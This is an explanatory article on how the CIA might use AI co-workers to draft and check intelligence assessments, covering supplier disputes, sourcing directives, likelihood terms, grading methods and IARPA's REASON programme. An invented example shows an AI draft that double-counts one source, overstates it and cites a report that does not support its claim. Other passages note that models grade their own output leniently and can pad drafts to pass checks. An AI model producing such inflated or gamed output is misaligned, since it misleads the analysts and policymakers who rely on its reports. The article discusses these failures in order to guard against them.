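Hegseth compared Anthropic with Raytheon, which sells missiles to the military and does not dictate how it uses them. The comparison makes a serious point about accountability, because Congress, the courts and elected officials decide what an intelligence agency may do, and nobody elected Anthropic's executives. A supplier's limits also have to be interpreted. Suppose the CIA obtains a foreign telephone company's records and finds thousands of calls involving Americans. Its lawyers might consider a search of the records lawful foreign intelligence, while the supplier might call it mass surveillance. If the supplier's interpretation prevails, a private company has decided a question of national security, perhaps during a crisis. The supplier might also add demands later. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the appeals court in May that there was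 a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

The case for the company is that a lawful act can still be dangerous or wrong. For decades, whatever the law allowed, a government could watch its citizens only as closely as its staff had time to read the records. Language models remove much of that limit, so surveillance could grow enormously without any change in the law. With weapons, the developer may know better than the buyer how often its model makes mistakes, and it has good reason not to sell the model for uses it considers unsuitable. The comparison with missiles is also weaker than it looks, because the seller of a missile knows what it is for, whereas the same copy of Claude can translate a newspaper or compile files on a million people.

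Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, argued more narrowly that a government that doesn't trust the model can stop buying it. That argument is harder to answer. Both sides can accept that the CIA may choose its suppliers and that a supplier may decline a customer. The court cases are about whether the government may also penalise a supplier that declines. Ellis's policy doesn't depend on the answer, because the CIA doesn't need a special label to buy from someone else.

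Anthropic's two limits would hardly affect an AI co-worker that edits a draft about a foreign army. The contract that the NSA was finalising in May could affect it more. According to The Decoder, it left out the "any lawful use" wording and barred the model from processing Americans' data, and the White House wanted to use it as a template for other companies. Reports about foreign subjects often mention Americans. If the CIA accepted such a clause and read it literally, its software would have to remove those passages before giving a report to the model. That would restrict analysts more than the restriction the Pentagon rejected.

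### What it takes to switch models

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was "simple to swap out the models", and the magazine reported that this takes minutes. Redoing what people have built around a model takes longer. Palantir's Maven, which the military uses for intelligence analysis and targeting, contained instructions and automated tasks built with Anthropic's coding tool, and one of Reuters' sources said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software. Some Pentagon staff went back to searching data by hand in Excel.

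In March Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months, or until between March and September 2027. The Pentagon moved much faster. In August officials said that close to 100 per cent of the military systems that had used Claude had a replacement, though Emil Michael's figure for September was about 90 per cent, so they may have been measuring different things. Probably one reason for the speed is that OpenAI's models were already approved for Top Secret work through Microsoft. When a replacement already has security approval, the agency mainly has to review its new connections to reports and drafts.

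The CIA would then have to find out whether the new model does the job as well, and that takes more testing than one might expect. Suppose the old model puts a fabrication in 2 per cent of its drafts and the agency wants to know whether the new one does so in 4 per cent. With 100 drafts from each, testers would expect two bad drafts against four, a difference that chance easily produces. A standard formula gives the number of drafts *n* needed from each model for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5 per cent level of significance:

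n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.02 and p₂ = 0.04, *n* is about 1,140 drafts per model. If a reviewer needs 15 minutes to check each draft against its sources, comparing two models takes about 570 hours. The agency would need separate tests for refusals, because the new supplier will have trained its model to decline different requests.

Developers also have to rewrite the standing instructions that a platform sends with every question. Wording that led the old model to use Directive 203's terms for probability may lead the new one to give bare percentages. Changing one instruction can spoil something else, so developers have to run the tests again.

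Analysts have to change their habits too. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that in the early stages of a switch she worried about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. People keep looking for the old model's mistakes while the new one makes different ones. If the old model left out warnings about a source's reliability, an analyst learns to check for them. The new model may keep every warning but count one official in country A's defence ministry as two sources, and the analyst may not think to look for that.

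### Whether several suppliers solve the problem

Michael said in May that the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying too much on one producer. Lockheed Martin said it expected "minimal impacts" from the order to remove Anthropic's products, because no part of its work relied on a single language model. That explanation is plausible, though a contractor has reason to reassure its largest customer. Using several models may also keep analysts' conclusions from becoming too alike.

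The protection works only if the CIA keeps the alternatives ready. A contract with a second company doesn't help much in an emergency if nobody has tested its model or written instructions for it. If the agency had ten analytic platforms and kept three models ready on each, it would have 30 combinations to test and maintain instead of ten, and more testing to do each time a supplier released a new version. It could save money by keeping a spare model only for the platforms analysts need most.

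Several suppliers may also insist on the same limits. Competition lets the CIA avoid one company's unusual demands, but it wouldn't help if the whole industry shared them. When OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified network in February, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the deal reflected the company's own bans on domestic mass surveillance and on using force without human responsibility. OpenAI was also building in safeguards on how its models behave, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026).

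Ellis's judgment that no company has a significant advantage is better supported for writing than for hacking. The Pentagon found other models for its analysts within months, though some users told Reuters that Claude was the best. But in the week of Ellis's speech, Anthropic announced a model so good at finding software flaws that the NSA kept using it despite the ban. A recently departed official told the New York Times that giving it up would have been "unilateral disarmament". The co-workers' tasks are mostly reading and writing, so the CIA should find it easier to change suppliers for them than for its cyber operations.

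Some of the dependence shifts to companies that analysts never deal with. The Pentagon's list of eight suppliers includes AWS, Microsoft and Oracle, which largely host models that others make, and Nvidia, whose chips most of the models need. Two competing models hosted in one company's cloud can fail together. The government can also cut off supply. Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 in June because of export controls, DiMolfetta reported.

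By May, the intelligence agencies lacked enough of Nvidia's newest chips to run current models from OpenAI and others, according to The Decoder, but Anthropic's Mythos could run on older ones. That supposedly made Mythos the only quick option for the NSA's classified networks, regardless of how many companies were willing to sell. The White House had approved $9 billion for new chips, subject to congressional approval. If the CIA has the same shortage, that money would widen its choice of models more than another contract would.

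## Drafting assessments and citing their sources

Ellis described mostly writing tasks for the models the CIA plans to put on its analytic platforms. The risk depends on the stage at which an analyst uses the model.

### Where a co-worker would enter the draft

An analyst starts by gathering reports. An AI co-worker could retrieve them and return a summary with links. *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an article in the CIA's own journal, says that generative AI might take over routine updates and summaries if people check them, but that its summaries "can also be full of lies". At this stage, the analyst can catch a made-up report fairly easily because its link leads nowhere, but it is harder to notice when the software has missed a real report, because nothing on the screen shows the omission.

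Next she outlines the paper, which means deciding what question it answers. If she asks the AI for an outline on when country C will close a strait, she will probably get headings on timing and method but none on whether C will close it. The paper would then be well organised but answer the wrong question, and an editor who sees only the finished draft might not notice.

The key judgments come next. The office that oversees the US intelligence agencies (ODNI) tells analysts in Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), to put the main message up front, so a busy reader may see little else. The risk is greatest here if the analyst asks the AI for a judgment and edits it instead of reaching her own first. AI-written assessments sound authoritative and analysts may give them too much weight, according to *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), another article in the CIA's journal.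 The platform could prompt her to enter her own estimate first and store it, to show later how often the AI's draft had changed her mind.

Intelligence prose uses some ordinary words as technical terms, so even small edits can change an assessment's meaning. An AI co-worker that changes "likely" to "probable" for variety mixes two official vocabularies. If it cuts "according to one official" to save space, it presents the official's claim as fact. Under Directive 203, the message a customer receives should be "the one the analyst intended to send", and the analyst can check that only if the platform marks every change.

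Faster drafting would shorten only part of the process. An analyst may get machine-generated results in seconds and still wait hours or days for coordination, source checks and approval, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It*. If a paper takes ten days, including two for drafting, halving the drafting time saves one day.

### The official scale of likelihood

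Directive 203 requires analysts to express likelihood with one of two sets of terms:

| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

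ODNI strongly discourages mixing the sets, and a product that mixes them must carry a disclaimer. The scale has no term for 0 or 100 per cent.

Confidence is separate from likelihood and concerns the quality of the evidence and reasoning. An analyst can be highly confident that a fair coin has a roughly even chance of landing heads, but she might have low confidence in her estimate that a secretive government has a roughly even chance of acting if it is based on one doubtful report. To keep readers from confusing the two, the directive bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. An editing tool that joins short sentences could easily break this rule by producing "We assess with high confidence that C will probably close the strait."

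People don't follow the scale consistently either. A former practitioner writing in The Cipher Brief called it "restrictive and cumbersome" and said analysts were unlikely to use it, defining "unlikely" as less than 30 per cent of the time, though the official range is 20 to 45 per cent. A language model is trained on the writing of millions of people who use these words just as loosely, so the platform has to supply the official definitions with each request. Simple software can then check that a draft uses only the approved terms, but it can't tell whether the term the analyst or model chose is the right one.

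### An invented example

The following case and its reports are invented. An analyst has five reports and has to judge whether country C will close a strait to shipping within 90 days.

| Report | Origin | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | CIA officer's meeting with an official in C's shipping ministry | The navy has orders to prepare to close the strait. The official heard this from a relative on the naval staff. |
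| 2 | Allied intelligence service | A government official says the navy has orders to close the strait. The description of the source mentions the same ministry and a relative in the navy. |
| 3 | Satellite photographs | Four minelaying ships have moved to a port beside the strait, as they did before exercises in each of the past two years. |
| 4 | Intercepted telephone call | C's state oil company has booked tankers through the strait for the next four months. |
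| 5 | Newspaper interview | The foreign minister calls closure "one option among many" if other countries impose new sanctions. |

She asks her co-worker for a key judgment, and it writes:

> Country C is very likely to close the strait within 90 days. Multiple independent sources confirm that the navy has orders to close it (reports 1 and 2), and it has moved minelayers into position (report 3). The foreign minister has announced that closure will follow new sanctions (report 5).

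The draft reads well, and every report it cites exists. But reports 1 and 2 almost certainly come from the same man, who was repeating what a relative told him. The allied version changes orders to prepare a closure into orders to carry one out, and the draft follows it. Report 5 doesn't support the sentence that cites it, because the minister mentioned an option but announced nothing. Software that checks only whether a cited document exists would pass that citation. The draft also leaves out the earlier exercises and the best evidence against a closure, the tanker bookings.

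"Very likely" means at least 80 per cent, far more than these reports justify. A rough calculation shows how much damage the double counting does by itself. Suppose the analyst starts at 10 per cent, because C has often threatened to close the strait and seldom acted. She then asks how much more probable each piece of evidence would be if C were going to close it than if it were not. She settles on 4 for the official's claim, 1.5 for the minelayers, 1.2 for the interview and 0.5 for the tanker bookings. Bayes' rule multiplies these ratios by the starting odds:

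(0.10 / 0.90) × 4 × 1.5 × 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.40

Odds of 0.40 correspond to a probability of 0.40 / 1.40, or about 29 per cent, which is "unlikely" on the official scale. If she counts the official's secondhand remark twice, the odds become 1.60 and the probability about 62 per cent, which is "likely". Analysts seldom calculate like this, and the multiplication assumes that the pieces of evidence are otherwise independent. But a person or a model that weighs the reports informally can make the same mistake, with no numbers to reveal it.

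A corrected version might read:

> Country C is unlikely to close the strait within 90 days. One official, repeating what a relative told him, said the navy has orders to prepare a closure (report 1). Four minelayers have moved to a port beside the strait, as they did before exercises in each of the past two years (report 3). C's state oil company has booked tankers through the strait for the next four months (report 4), and the foreign minister has called closure one option among many (report 5). We have low confidence in this judgment because the only account of naval orders is secondhand. If the oil company cancelled its bookings, we would reconsider.

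The corrected text is longer and less striking, and someone had to read all five reports to write it. Reading five reports takes minutes. With 200, the analyst would be tempted to rely on the co-worker's summary, and summaries tend to omit details like the shared source in reports 1 and 2.

### What an assessment has to cite

Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires a numbered endnote whenever an assessment names a source, and whenever a specific part of the analysis, such as a judgment or a confidence level, depends on one. The note identifies who produced the source, when, and how a reader can find it. It should cite the most original source that presents the information in a usable form, so an analyst shouldn't cite a summary when she can cite the report it summarizes.

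Readers also need to know how good the source is. A source descriptor covers matters such as the person's access, motives and possible bias. For intelligence reports, the analyst must take the descriptor from the report. If she changes it substantially, she must mark the change and give a reason. An AI co-worker that shortened "heard this from a relative on the naval staff" to "well-placed official" would break that rule and make the source look better than he is.

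ODNI strongly encourages a further statement on the sources as a whole, including which matter most and which corroborate or contradict one another. In the strait paper, the analyst would use this statement to say that reports 1 and 2 probably share a source. The directive also forbids adding optional references merely to show how much research went into a paper. That rule has become more useful now that a model can attach 30 references to a page in seconds. In a crisis, an agency may send out a paper without full sourcing, but it must reissue it with its sources within 30 days.

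Much of this is clerical work that software could do well. The safest design would have the model return only a report's identifying number and let an ordinary database program fill in the endnote and copy the descriptor word for word. The model then couldn't invent a title or overstate a source's credibility in the descriptor, but it could still cite a real report for a sentence the report doesn't support.

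### Why a model's answer is not a source

A co-worker's answer shouldn't count as a source, even though Directive 206 defines sources broadly enough to include a tweet or a database. The model has no access to country C. If its answer came from the five reports, the analyst should cite those reports, following the rule on original sources. If it came from the training data, nobody can tell which text it came from, how old that text was or whether its author knew the subject. The analyst should then find a document that supports the claim or, if she can't, leave the claim out. A second model's agreement doesn't corroborate the claim if both models learned from much the same text.

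Some AI output contains information that no earlier document states. If software counts the minelayers in each of 10,000 satellite photographs, the counts are new, and a reader needs to know which program made them and how often it is wrong. The photographs remain the evidence, but the citation also has to describe the processing.

The intelligence agencies adopted rules for citing AI on 2 December 2024, in a standard called ICS 206-01. It covers citations of both generative AI and systems that classify data, Federal News Network reported, and it applies to assessments that draw on all kinds of intelligence as well as to open-source products. Pangea Research explains in a guide to the standard that analysts have to give enough detail for a reader to judge what the tool contributed, because a different model version, prompt or setting can change the result.

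According to the guide, the standard treats AI tools as sources. That works as a rule for footnotes, much as a paper might name the translator of a document, but the footnote shouldn't count as evidence that the claim is true. The standard concerns publicly and commercially available information, so it doesn't settle how to cite a model that has summarised secret reports from spies, as the CIA's AI co-workers would often do.

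More broadly, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or Directive 505, requires agencies to tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI "produced or substantially influenced" the data they receive. Agencies may omit the notice for operational or security reasons or to protect sources and methods. The directive dates from the last days of the Biden administration, and the Trump administration amended it without removing the notice requirement.

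The phrase "substantially influenced" will be hard to apply once every platform has an AI co-worker. Proposing the key judgment should count and correcting a comma shouldn't, but it is unclear whether rewording a judgment the analyst had already reached should. If the CIA labels every paper to be safe, readers will learn nothing from the label. A short note on which parts the model drafted would be more useful.

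CIA analysts were still experimenting in 2026 with how to evaluate, validate and cite insights that AI had helped produce, Ellis said, according to The Cipher Brief.

### When the same question gets two answers

Two former CIA managers discussed these problems on a panel at the April summit. Wayne McCool had been associate deputy director for analysis, and Bruce Frost now works for Rhombus Power, which has a commercial interest in the subject. The recording of their panel, Intel at the Edge's *Is AI Actually Useful for Intelligence Analysis?*, lists sections titled "The Sourcing Problem" and "The Repeatability Problem with LLMs" (large language models). SCSP's summary of the summit does not give their conclusions on either topic. It reports McCool's view that analysts should experiment broadly without exposing unrefined output to policymakers, and Frost's view that AI helps provide credible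 assessments faster.

McCool also argued that the true measure of success was scalability and completeness. The strait draft would lose marks on completeness for leaving out the tanker bookings. Neither measure would catch the double counting or the false citation, so the agency would need to measure accuracy too.

Repeatability is a problem because a language model usually chooses each word partly at random. It gives every candidate word *i* a score *z*, and the software turns the scores into probabilities with a setting called temperature, *T*:

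P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose that when the draft has to state a likelihood, the model gives "likely" a probability of 60 per cent and "unlikely" 40 per cent. Two analysts who ask the same question will get different words 48 per cent of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). The 60 per cent is the probability that "likely" is the next word, not an estimate of what country C will do.

Lowering the temperature towards zero makes the software pick the highest-scoring word almost every time. The two analysts would then usually both get "likely", but the answer would be no better supported. It could still change when a new report entered the index or the agency installed a new model.

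This is another reason not to rest a judgment on a model's answer. A reader who follows an endnote to report 4 finds the same words the analyst saw, but a reader who repeats the analyst's question to the model may get a different answer. If the answer matters, the analyst has to save it. Directive 206 already requires agencies to keep a record, for at least a year, of sources that may disappear, and it gives the transcript of a chat session as an example. In 2015 that example presumably referred to conversations between people, but the rule suits an AI co-worker well.

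Asking the model why it chose "likely" doesn't solve the problem, because the reasons current models readily give don't necessarily describe how they arrived at the word. The reasons may still be good, and the analyst can check them against the reports. Amy McAuliffe, who joined McCool and Frost on a separate panel, said that confidence in AI depends on its ability to explain its reasoning and that no AI in government or industry can yet do this, according to NSDPI's *Expert Panel Scrutinizes the Tradecraft Implications of AI*.

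### The first AI-generated intelligence report

Ellis said in April that the CIA had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Accounts differ on what the AI did, so his disclosure doesn't settle whether AI can draft assessments.

Politico called the report "autonomous", while SCSP, which hosted the speech, called it "AI-assisted". Eight days later, Semafor described a report written without human involvement. Defense One said only that the agency used AI to generate a report in 2025. None of them quotes Ellis describing it. "Autonomous" and "AI-assisted" could refer to the same procedure if software wrote the whole text and an officer read it before release.

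The accounts also don't make clear what kind of report it was. Legal Tech Monitor called it a milestone for the Directorate of Operations, the part of the CIA that recruits spies and passes on what they provide. If that is right, it was probably a raw report, and the AI may have put an officer's notes or a stolen document into the standard format. That would be useful, but it wouldn't require estimating probabilities or weighing sources against each other.

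The link to the directorate rests on one blog post that is careless elsewhere. The agencies' vocabulary gives the link some support, since Directive 206 refers to analytic assessments "based predominantly on intelligence reports", which means that intelligence reports are the raw material for assessments. But Ellis was addressing a public audience and may have used the phrase loosely.

It is safe to conclude that the CIA produced at least one report with substantial help from AI, probably in 2025. It was more likely a raw report than a finished assessment, though the evidence is thin. Semafor's claim that no human took part has the least support, because its brief item adds no detail to the adjective Politico used. Minimal human involvement would not be unique to the CIA, since The Cipher Brief reports, in a passage on imagery analysis, that some AI-generated products already reach senior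 policymakers that way. No public evidence shows that the CIA's report contained a key judgment, so the report is weak evidence that an AI co-worker can draft one.

### How well models cite and summarise

Better evidence, from outside the intelligence agencies, shows that citations are a weakness. In *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (2025), Kevin Wu and colleagues split models' answers to medical questions into individual statements and checked each one against the sources cited. When GPT-4o searched the web, about 30 per cent of its statements lacked support in those sources, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. Most of the checking was automatic, though the researchers compared the results with doctors' verdicts.

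Summaries can also overstate their sources. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Most of the models drew broader conclusions than the texts did, even when instructed to be accurate. In a direct comparison, the odds of an overly broad claim were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people. A typical change is from "the treatment worked in this trial" to "the treatment works". The strait draft made the same kind of change when it presented an official's account of naval orders as confirmed orders.

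Both studies tested models that developers have since replaced, and neither used intelligence reports, so their percentages are a poor guide to how the CIA's AI co-workers would perform now. Even a much lower error rate would matter in a long paper. If an assessment has 40 citations and each independently has a 2 per cent chance of failing to support its sentence, the chance of at least one bad citation is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55 per cent. If each has a 0.5 per cent chance of failing, the chance of at least one bad citation is about 18 per cent.

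Someone therefore has to check every citation that a key judgment depends on. Models that grade writing tend to give their own output higher scores, so a second copy of the model, though convenient to use, might check the first one's draft too leniently.

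## Checking drafts and testing conclusions

Ellis said the AI co-workers would compare drafts with the tradecraft standards, and Politico's reporter added that they would test conclusions. Comparing drafts with the standards is much easier for software to do well than testing conclusions, though some of the standards also require knowledge of the subject.

### The nine tradecraft standards

In 2002 the intelligence agencies produced a faulty estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. In response, Congress passed a law two years later that led ODNI to write the formal standards, as McMahon recounts in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (2024). ODNI requires every agency to grade its own papers against them and report on this each year, so people at the CIA already do this grading. An AI co-worker could grade every draft before publication.

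| Standard | What software can check in the text | What takes knowledge of the subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the quality of sources, data and methods | Each source has a description that matches the original report | Whether the source deserves that description |
| 2. Express and explain uncertainty | Each main judgment has an approved likelihood term and a reason for the uncertainty | Whether the probability is reasonable |
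| 3. Separate information from assumptions and judgments | The draft labels its assumptions and explains what follows if they are wrong | Whether the argument rests on an assumption nobody wrote down |
| 4. Analyse alternatives | The draft gives another explanation and signs that would point to it | Whether that alternative is a serious one |
| 5. Show relevance and implications | The draft states implications for the United States | Whether policymakers need to know this now |
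| 6. Argue clearly and logically | The main message comes first and no statements conflict | Whether the evidence supports the conclusion |
| 7. Explain any change from earlier judgments | The draft mentions the previous paper's judgment | Whether the stated reason for the change is the real one |
| 8. Make accurate judgments | The judgment specifies what will happen, when and how probably | Whether it is right |
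| 9. Use visual information where it helps | The figures in a chart agree with the text | Whether the picture makes the evidence look firmer than it is |

The faulty draft about country C, which called the closure of the strait "very likely", would pass several of the text checks because it uses an approved term, puts its main message first and cites a report for every claim. A checker would flag the lack of an alternative explanation. The co-worker could then add "C may only be holding an exercise, but this is very unlikely", and the draft would pass that check too without being any better. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief warns that tradecraft can become a "performative" exercise. Automatic checking increases that risk because the same software can write the missing sentence as quickly as it can find the gap.

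McMahon, a government analyst who wrote the report during a fellowship at Harvard, worked out what standards 3 and 4 would require of an AI tool. In one example, a surveillance team reports that a suspected spy drove through red lights and the wrong way down a one-way street. The tool should give those facts before it calls the driving evasive, and it should cite a source for what counts as evasive. If a later report shows that someone else was driving, the tool should revise its conclusion. Many readers would miss that the strait draft presents a judgment as fact when it says C has moved minelayers "into position". The photographs show only four ships in a port.

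Nobody can check the accuracy of a forecast on the day it appears. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, by people who are building an AI-based intelligence team, proposes recording each judgment as data, leaving it unaltered and scoring it when the outcome is known. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

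Brier score = (p − o)²

A lower score is better. If C leaves the strait open, a forecast of 29 per cent scores 0.08 and a forecast of 85 per cent scores 0.72. A single outcome proves little, because unlikely things happen. But over several hundred judgments, the average would show whether AI-checked papers were more accurate than the others. The agency would have to choose at random which papers to check, because analysts might otherwise use the checker mainly on the hard ones.

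### How a model grades a draft

A language model needs a written scoring guide to grade consistently. For standard 4, a draft might earn one point for mentioning an alternative, a second for giving its likelihood and the assumptions behind it, and a third for listing signs that would make it more likely. The platform sends the model this guide, the draft and the reports it cites. Before giving each score, the model has to quote the passage that justifies it. An ordinary program can then catch invented quotations by checking that the quoted words appear in the draft, which takes very little computing.

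The agency also has to find out whether the model's grades match those of experienced people. The percentage of matching grades can be misleading when most of the material is sound. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) describes an evaluation of systems that answer questions from documents, in which assessors check each sentence against the document it cites. The organisers compare automatic labels with human ones using measures such as Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that chance would produce:

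κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which two graders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose a person checks 100 citations and finds ten bad ones, while a model rejects five, including three of those ten. The two agree on 91 of the 100, even though the model missed seven of the ten bad citations. They would agree on 86 by chance, so kappa is 0.05 / 0.14, or about 0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

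The CIA has published no such figure for the tradecraft standards. Even a low figure might not reflect a flaw in the model, since human graders may disagree with each other too. According to van Gelder's *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound* (2019), the document that describes ODNI's rating scale does not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot easily test a model on it. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* took a first step towards finding out whether Directive 203 can measure the quality of reasoning. It began with artificial problems that contain all the information needed to solve them, so graders can compare each answer with a known standard, whereas the answer for the strait will not be known until the 90 days are over.

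Besides favouring their own writing, models may prefer longer drafts, and the order in which they are shown two drafts can affect which one they choose. To measure a model's preference for its own writing, the CIA could collect pairs of papers that experienced people rated equally, one by an analyst and one by the model. An unbiased grader would choose the model's paper about half the time. A grader from another supplier should be less biased, which is one more reason to buy from several companies. But two models trained on much the same text may favour the same kind of prose.

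Another way to test a grader is to plant errors in drafts. *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026) did this with reports by analysts who monitor computer networks for attacks. One of its rules for adding errors was to remove words such as "because" and "therefore" or make them vague, so the reports sounded conclusive but didn't justify their conclusions. The researchers then judged by hand whether the model's comments covered each point in the reference comments clearly, partly or not at all.

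The CIA could plant errors in its old papers, for instance by presenting one source as two or by deleting the best contrary report. A deleted report leaves no trace in the draft, so a checker would have to search the agency's reports to find it.

### REASON, the intelligence agencies' own attempt

The US intelligence agencies have already tried to build a checker that searches for missing evidence. In 2023 their research agency, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), invited bids for a programme called REASON. IARPA's *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023) illustrates the need for it with the case of "Curveball", a source who made up his information. Before the Iraq war, he supplied nearly all the agencies' information about Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons facilities, and the agencies discounted or ignored contrary evidence.

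Analysts already had structured techniques to guard against such mistakes. But many take a lot of extra time, and analysts do not use them widely, according to the contract notice, SAM Daily's *Broad Agency Announcement (BAA) for Rapid Explanation, Analysis and Sourcing Online (REASON)* (2023). REASON would work like a grammar checker, commenting on a draft while the analyst wrote. It had to find further evidence for and against the judgment, identify strengths and weaknesses in the reasoning, and turn both into useful comments. It would not write the report, whereas Ellis's co-workers would both write and check, so a model that misreads a report when drafting may misread it again when checking.

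IARPA's answers to questions from bidders describe the planned tests. Each round would have about 25 problems for each of the three tasks. The systems would search at least 25 years of output from at least 20 major news outlets, and could return up to eight pieces of evidence per report, with the most important first. IARPA planned to score the list with a version of discounted cumulative gain, a measure that gives less credit to items further down. It left the exact formula for later, but a common form is:

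DCG = Σᵢ relᵢ / log₂(i + 1)

In this formula, relᵢ is the relevance of the item in position *i*. An item in eighth place adds 32 per cent of what it would add to the score in first place. IARPA would also give less credit for repetition. In the strait case, a system that put the tanker bookings first would score higher than one that began with five newspaper reports of the minister's threat.

For the reasoning task, a system could list up to eight strengths and weaknesses. IARPA wanted it to distinguish sound reasoning from good writing and mere persuasiveness. This is hard for both language models and people because fluent text hides weak arguments.

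In a final exam for each phase, people working alone would write reports with the tool's help, and raters would score them on six of the nine standards (sourcing, uncertainty, assumptions, alternatives, logic and accuracy). This is the right test because the tool's comments are useful only if they lead to better reports. One questioner doubted that there would be enough reports to detect a difference between people with and without the AI. IARPA replied that the test plan would cover this.

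IARPA planned nearly four years of development and warned that success was not guaranteed. Its programme page, *REASON*, lists no winning contractors or results. The technology has also changed since 2023. Contractors could not connect their systems to ChatGPT or GPT-4 and had to deliver self-contained packages, though these could include open models. The tests may therefore be more useful to the CIA now than the tools, because it could run the tests on any model it is considering.

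REASON's designers assumed that analysts mainly lacked time to look for evidence and examine their reasoning. In *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence*, Warren, Menthe and colleagues (2025) first asked what the US Air Force found hard about making sense of information. According to RAND, the research organisation that published the report, they mapped the whole process, identified the biggest difficulties and proposed AI tools for them. They also recommended planning for a loss of analysts' skills, perhaps by building datasets for training. RAND says other organisations can use the same approach. At the CIA, it might show that analysts seldom forget a likelihood term but often miss a relevant report. In that case, the agency should spend its money on better search before it builds a grader.

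### Competing hypotheses

The best-known structured technique for testing a conclusion is the analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. It is meant to counter people's tendency to settle on one explanation and then collect evidence for it. The analyst compares several explanations, looks for evidence against each, and rates how strongly each piece of evidence conflicts with each explanation. She provisionally prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it, then checks whether that result depends on evidence that could be wrong.

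For the strait, the analyst might compare three explanations. In this table 0 means no conflict, 1 some conflict and 2 strong conflict.

| Evidence | C will close the strait | C is only threatening to | C is holding an exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report 1: official says the navy has orders to prepare a closure | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Report 2: allied service says the navy has orders to close the strait | 0 | 2 | 2 |
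| Report 3: four minelayers have moved to a nearby port | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Report 4: state oil company has booked tankers for four months | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Report 5: minister calls closure "one option among many" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **1** | **2** | **3** |
| **Total without report 2** | **1** | **0** | **1** |

With all five reports, closure has the least evidence against it. But report 2 is almost certainly an exaggerated repeat of report 1. Without report 2, the best explanation is that C is only threatening. The ranking depends on one doubtful report, so the analyst's most useful next step is to ask the allied service about its source. If she stops trusting the official and removes report 1 too, there is no evidence against either a threat or an exercise, but there is still some against closure.

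The minelayers fit all three explanations, so they don't affect the ranking, even though they look alarming. *GroundWork* (2026) found the same problem in real documents. In one test, its software used five public assessments to compare two opposed judgments about the supply of rare-earth magnets. Neither judgment had good support, and much of the evidence described conditions that both sides shared. An analyst who looked only for evidence supporting the judgment she favoured could have counted those conditions in its favour.

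The totals are not probabilities, and they leave out weak support, such as the slight weight the minelayers had in the earlier Bayes' rule calculation. They also grow when the same evidence is repeated. If a co-worker found ten press articles based on report 2 and gave each its own row, the two peaceful explanations would each gain another 20 points.

### Where a model helps and where it misleads

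With 200 reports and six explanations, the table needs 1,200 ratings. A model can produce a first version in minutes, which removes the main reason analysts skip the method. The Cipher Brief's opinion article argues that AI makes testing alternatives more important and more achievable. *LLM SATs FTW* (Roberts, 2025), a conference talk on using language models for structured techniques, shows interest among security analysts too. But the analyst still has to check the ratings that decide the ranking, which in the strait table are the scores for report 2.

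A model can also suggest explanations the analyst hasn't considered. For example, it might propose that the official's relative heard an order given in an exercise where officers practised preparing a closure. Report 1 would then no longer count against the exercise explanation. The model can also list evidence that ought to exist. If C meant to mine the strait, it would probably load mines onto the ships and warn its own merchant fleet, but none of the five reports mentions either. The analyst could ask for new photographs of the port.

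But some suggestions will be plausible and wrong. Suppose the co-worker proposes that a group of naval officers plans to close the strait without telling the government. This hypothesis fits all five reports, even the tanker bookings, because the oil company wouldn't know about the plot. It therefore scores zero and goes to the top of the table. An analyst who has followed C's navy for years might dismiss it because she knows that the president's brother commands the minelayers, but a newcomer might put it in the paper. The method counts only conflicts with the evidence, so it favours any story invented to fit, and language models are very good at inventing them.

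Models struggled with this kind of reasoning in early tests on intelligence-style documents. *LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents* (2024) found that they wrote good reports from evidence they were given but were weak at speculation. In one case, a model treated two people as one because their names were similar. Preliminary tests of OpenAI's o1, then new, showed substantial improvement, and several stronger generations have followed, so the study is a poor guide to current models' abilities. It does show the need to check whether anything besides a resemblance connects two facts.

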